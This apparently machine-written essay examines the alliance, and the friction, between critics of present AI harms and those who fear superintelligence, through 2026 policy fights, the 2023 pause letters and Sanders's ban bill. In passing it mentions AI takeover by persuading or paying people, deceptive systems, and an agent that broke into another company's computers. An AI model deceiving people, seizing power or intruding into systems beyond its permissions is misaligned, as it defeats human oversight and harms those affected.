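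| Limits on data centres | Neighbours would face less noise and less strain on water and power. | Companies would have less computing power for training bigger models. | Serves both while the limits last |
| Breaking up companies | A few executives would have less power over workers and customers. | More companies might join the race, with less room for caution. | Can conflict |
| Public ownership | The public would get some of the profits and a say in how companies use AI. | A government could slow down without answering to shareholders, but might race other governments. | Depends on the government |
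| Open release of models | Small firms and researchers could use and study AI without a big company's permission. | Anyone could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. | Conflicts for the most capable models |
| Licensing of large developers | A regulator could demand proof of fair treatment before granting a licence. | A regulator could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. | Serves both, but may shield big companies from small rivals |
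| A pause or ban | Lawmakers would have time to deal with AI already in use. | Companies would stop the work most likely to end in loss of control. | Serves both only if lawmakers use the time |

People can support whistleblower protection without agreeing on much else. Timnit Gebru, who left Google, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, have very different views about catastrophe. But a law that let employees report concerns to a regulator and keep their jobs would protect people who share either one's worries.

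Liability also has supporters on the right. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, wants AI companies to be criminally liable if their chatbots encourage suicide or form sexual relationships with young people, according to RSN's *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. The threat of a lawsuit works less well for the biggest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A law could make companies insure against the full damage. If a release had a 1% chance of doing £5 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be £50 billion, so a company that stood to gain £10 billion would wait. But no insurer could pay £5 trillion, and nobody would be left to claim after an extinction.

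### Competition law and open models

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models could look a lot like that. Suppose three companies each spend £10 billion a year on training and agree to skip a year. They save £30 billion between them, and their customers keep paying for the old models. Somebody who worries about superintelligence might think the delay sensible, but anyone worried about monopoly would call it a cartel.

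Governments could avoid the conflict by ordering every developer to slow down, since obeying a law isn't a private agreement between rivals. They could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as long as the companies published the terms and a regulator attended the meetings. Both options would give critics of monopoly some protection against a deal that was really about saving money.

Breaking up companies raises a similar problem. In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built, five teams that strongly minded losing had a 73% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 33% for two. Splitting one AI laboratory into several could therefore make the race more dangerous. But a regulator could reduce a company's power without adding another laboratory by separating its AI laboratory from its search engine or its cloud computing business.

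Open release is harder to settle. It means letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set by training. A hospital could then adapt the model without sending patients' records to a large American company or depending on that company's prices. But a terrorist could download it too, whereas a company that kept the model on its own computers could at least close the terrorist's account. If a million people downloaded a model and each had a one in a million chance of using it to attempt a terrible attack, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one attempt.

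How serious this conflict is depends on what the model can do. An open photo classifier poses little danger, and people who think language models are elaborate autocomplete will see little danger in an open language model either. One compromise is to keep the weights private but let approved researchers examine them. This would help someone looking for racial bias, but not a small firm that wanted to stop depending on OpenAI.

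### The letters of March 2023

The best-known exchange between the two camps began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a pause.

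The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four published a response three days after the letter through DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they objected that the letter directed the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

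In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor), and that ignoring harms already happening was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The two sides were surprisingly close on what to do. The subtitle of the Stochastic Parrots paper is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and the letter's signatories asked companies to stop making bigger ones. They also recommended audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Bender and her co-authors could have supported a pause for their own reasons, but signing would have meant endorsing a text about digital minds that they considered nonsense. They might have been more likely to sign a shorter letter that requested the pause without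 giving reasons.

### Academic proposals to join the two kinds of work

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh anticipated this dispute in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that it was a mistake to see privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the risks of superhuman AI, and that researchers working on either had good reasons to take the other seriously.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels caused some of the trouble, because "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several ideas. They proposed splitting the distinction into four dimensions, including how advanced the AI is and how far away its effects are. A government could install a face recognition system this year and use it to suppress opposition for the next fifty, so research on that system covers both present technology and long-term effects. According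 to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the division between the two communities makes it harder for researchers to notice relevant work on the other side.

Some of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and clearer labels can't remove it. *Bridging the gap*, by Stix and Maas, suggests working around it with an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for when people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, somebody who fears discrimination and somebody who fears an AI takeover can both vote for independent audits.

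These proposals don't seem to have changed how most researchers work, since studies of co-authorship up to 2025 found that people in the two fields still mostly wrote papers with others in their own field. One reason may be that the invitations came mainly from one side. Carina Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded, and his critics might reasonably have wondered who would set the agenda.

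### The left's dispute of 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from universities to left-wing magazines. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* opens with Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complaining that the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future, and the article agrees with him. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which all describe language models as machines that predict or rearrange words and can't really think, learn or understand. According to Transformer, this view comes largely from Bender and the Stochastic Parrots paper, and many on the left now consider the question settled.

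Transformer and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman have both compared dismissing AI because it "just predicts the next word" to climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, even though its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds far too small to matter. Similarly, a system may have to learn a lot about the world to predict words well, so the description is less reassuring than it sounds. Developers also now train models in other ways, such as rewarding them for answers that people prefer.

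The comparison works well for this mistake, because knowing how something works on a small scale doesn't show how large its effects will be. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Computers checked every step, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct, after some early news reports had called it unverified. The proof is very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only rearrange old text. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, while AI experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction.

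Transformer also goes too far if it means that the left has ignored AI altogether. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that the heads of the American labour federation AFL-CIO, the car workers' union and a large teachers' union joined Sanders at a press conference about AI and jobs. Gebru and Kate Crawford studied AI's effects for years before most politicians had heard of it. But much of the left did dismiss the possibility that AI would become extremely capable.

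After Coxon's resignation in September, Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, wrote on X that he was still confused about how AI could kill everyone. In the post, which Jacobin quotes, he asked whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret laboratory and make a deadly virus. That is a fair question, and people who predict extinction ought to answer it. Part of the answer is that an AI might not need a robot if it could persuade or pay people to do the work. Scientists have already used AI to design complete viral genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses that infect bacteria. But those scientists had a laboratory and meant no harm, and making a virus that kills bacteria is very far from making one that could kill everyone.

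Robinson's magazine, Current Affairs, has since taken a position that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why ruthless private companies have so much power over the future. The title puts executives in a difficult position, because they are misleading the public if they don't believe their own warnings and should stop if they do.

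Others on the left have changed their minds more completely. A veteran activist against war and racism wrote in Common Dreams that AI had once seemed less pressing than war or climate change, but the uncontrolled race to build it was now "the most urgent threat humanity faces". The activist asks unions and climate, peace and civil rights groups to make democratic control of AI a central demand, and also asks whom an aligned AI would be aligned with, since a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be terrible for everybody else. That question connects the two concerns better than most of the academic proposals do, because it allows for the same system being dangerous whether or not it obeys the people in control.

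### Bernie Sanders

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, is the best-known politician to hold both views. He has attacked billionaires for decades, and his first big warning about AI was about work. In October 2025 his office estimated that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he added a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace people in controlling the planet.

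In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists the conditions, which include federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and approval by local communities. To support the plan, Sanders quoted the 2023 pause letter and several heads of AI companies in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The bill also cites a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported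 it.

That April, Sanders hosted a discussion with four scientists, two of them from China. Michael Holmes, writing for the German website NachDenkSeiten, reports that Max Tegmark of MIT saw a more than 20% chance that uncontrolled AI development would lead to extinction, and that David Krueger of the University of Montreal saw a more than 50% chance. Holmes hopes Sanders will convince the left, but worries that AI could then become a partisan issue, as climate change did.

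Sanders called AI a national emergency in the Senate on 2 December 2026, although only the president can declare one, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. He said that people who called him an alarmist were asking the public to trust the honesty of multibillionaires such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

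Mitchell had used rich men's involvement as a reason to distrust the warnings, but Sanders thinks it is a reason to distrust the reassurance. His argument has the practical advantage of not depending on whether billionaires are sincere about the danger. Anyone who thinks they are greedy and careless has a good reason not to let them build something dangerous without supervision.

His policies partly conflict. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies to create a public fund, which would pay Americans $1,000 a year. The fund would give people power over the industry, but it would also give them a stake in its growth, and so a reason to vote against anything that makes the companies less valuable, such as a ban on their most ambitious product.

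### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its main provisions are these:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, which includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
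- A ban on systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as helping to design biological weapons or deceiving people.
- A pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a way to review models. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that this covers systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- Approval from the department before companies release advanced systems to the public.
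- Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forcing them to dissolve.
- A duty for the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The limit of 10²⁵ calculations addresses Mitchell's 2023 complaint that nobody could tell what a pause would cover. But engineers keep finding ways to train models with fewer calculations, so the department would have to keep lowering the limit. If the number needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that took 4 × 10²⁵ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in two years and would no longer be above the limit.

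Several employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Others who fear superintelligence are less keen on the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

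The most damaging criticism is about the bill's wording. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that one forbidden trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors wrote in their announcement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right, the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess or fund systems that companies already use. People could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

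The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. The announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. But Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but it might stop much more than its title suggests.

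Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) disputes the case for any ban, arguing that people's choices caused most of the "rogue" incidents and that nobody can predict what AI will become. It also complains that Sanders, when asked on a podcast, did not deny that his data centre moratorium could cause a recession. The point about prediction gives Townhall limited support, because people who can't predict what AI will do can't be confident that it will be safe either. But uncertainty does make a temporary pause easier to defend than a permanent ban. OpenAI has proposed raising the limits on AI gradually as safety methods improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Under the bill, Congress would have to pass another law before anybody could build superintelligence, however good those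 methods became.

Another common objection is competition with China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated over nuclear weapons with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the American pause would begin without waiting for a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to this.

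People who worry about present harms would get less from this bill than from the data centre moratorium. No provision in the sponsors' announcement specifically addresses discrimination or working conditions, and the pause would not cover a biased hiring tool trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. The new department might eventually write rules for such tools, but its main tasks are to look for and remove dangerous abilities.

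As of December 2026, the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in January. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, including many Republicans. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would only stop AI from improving itself without better controls, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

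### Whether such alliances last

Sanders has found allies who disagree with him about nearly everything else. He and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and in September they attended the same conference on AI. In the November elections, American voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), though Landes counts about 33 of 45.

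Landes adds that these voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and local infrastructure. They may help slow AI down without caring whether it slows down, which makes this a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Such an agreement could break if companies keep the voluntary promises the White House has obtained from them about power supply and the cost of infrastructure, because some residents may then have no more reason to object.

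Suppose some residents value a moratorium at 10 points because it would keep their bills down, and it has a 40% chance of passing. Supporting it is worth 4 points on average. A company then offers to pay for its own electricity. The residents value that at 5 points and it has a 90% chance of happening, so the offer is worth 4.5 on average. They take it, and the campaign against superintelligence loses their support. But if they also valued slowing AI down at 2 points, the moratorium would be worth 40% of 12, or 4.8, and they would stay. In this example, the alliance can hold without agreement about superintelligence, as long as the residents care about slowing AI more than an eighth as much as they care about their bills.

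Some possible allies give no weight to the danger of superintelligence. When Meta's head of AI warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered that there was no risk of that, and that "the risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists", according to Common Dreams. She could still support rules on surveillance or audits of what the systems can do, but she would find it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence because she thinks it isn't coming.

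In one way, a ban on superintelligence should be easy to accept for sceptics who think nobody can build it, because the ban would stop nothing they value. The pause would affect systems that exist now, but sceptics who already dislike those systems might welcome that.

The sceptics' real objection is to the message. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors raised this objection in 2023, and Richard Seymour did in 2026. If left-wing senators say that AI companies are about to build a godlike machine, investors hear it from people with no reason to flatter the companies. If the law passed, a company couldn't make money from a product that would put its executives in prison. But a bill with little chance of passing could give companies publicity without prohibiting the product.

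Campaigners could reduce this problem by describing what AI has done and leaving out what it might become. A rule could require a company to stop testing an agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, until outsiders have found out why. Somebody who thinks the agent is a badly supervised program and somebody who thinks it is an early step towards a takeover could both support that rule. They would disagree about a permanent ban, unless one of them changed their mind.
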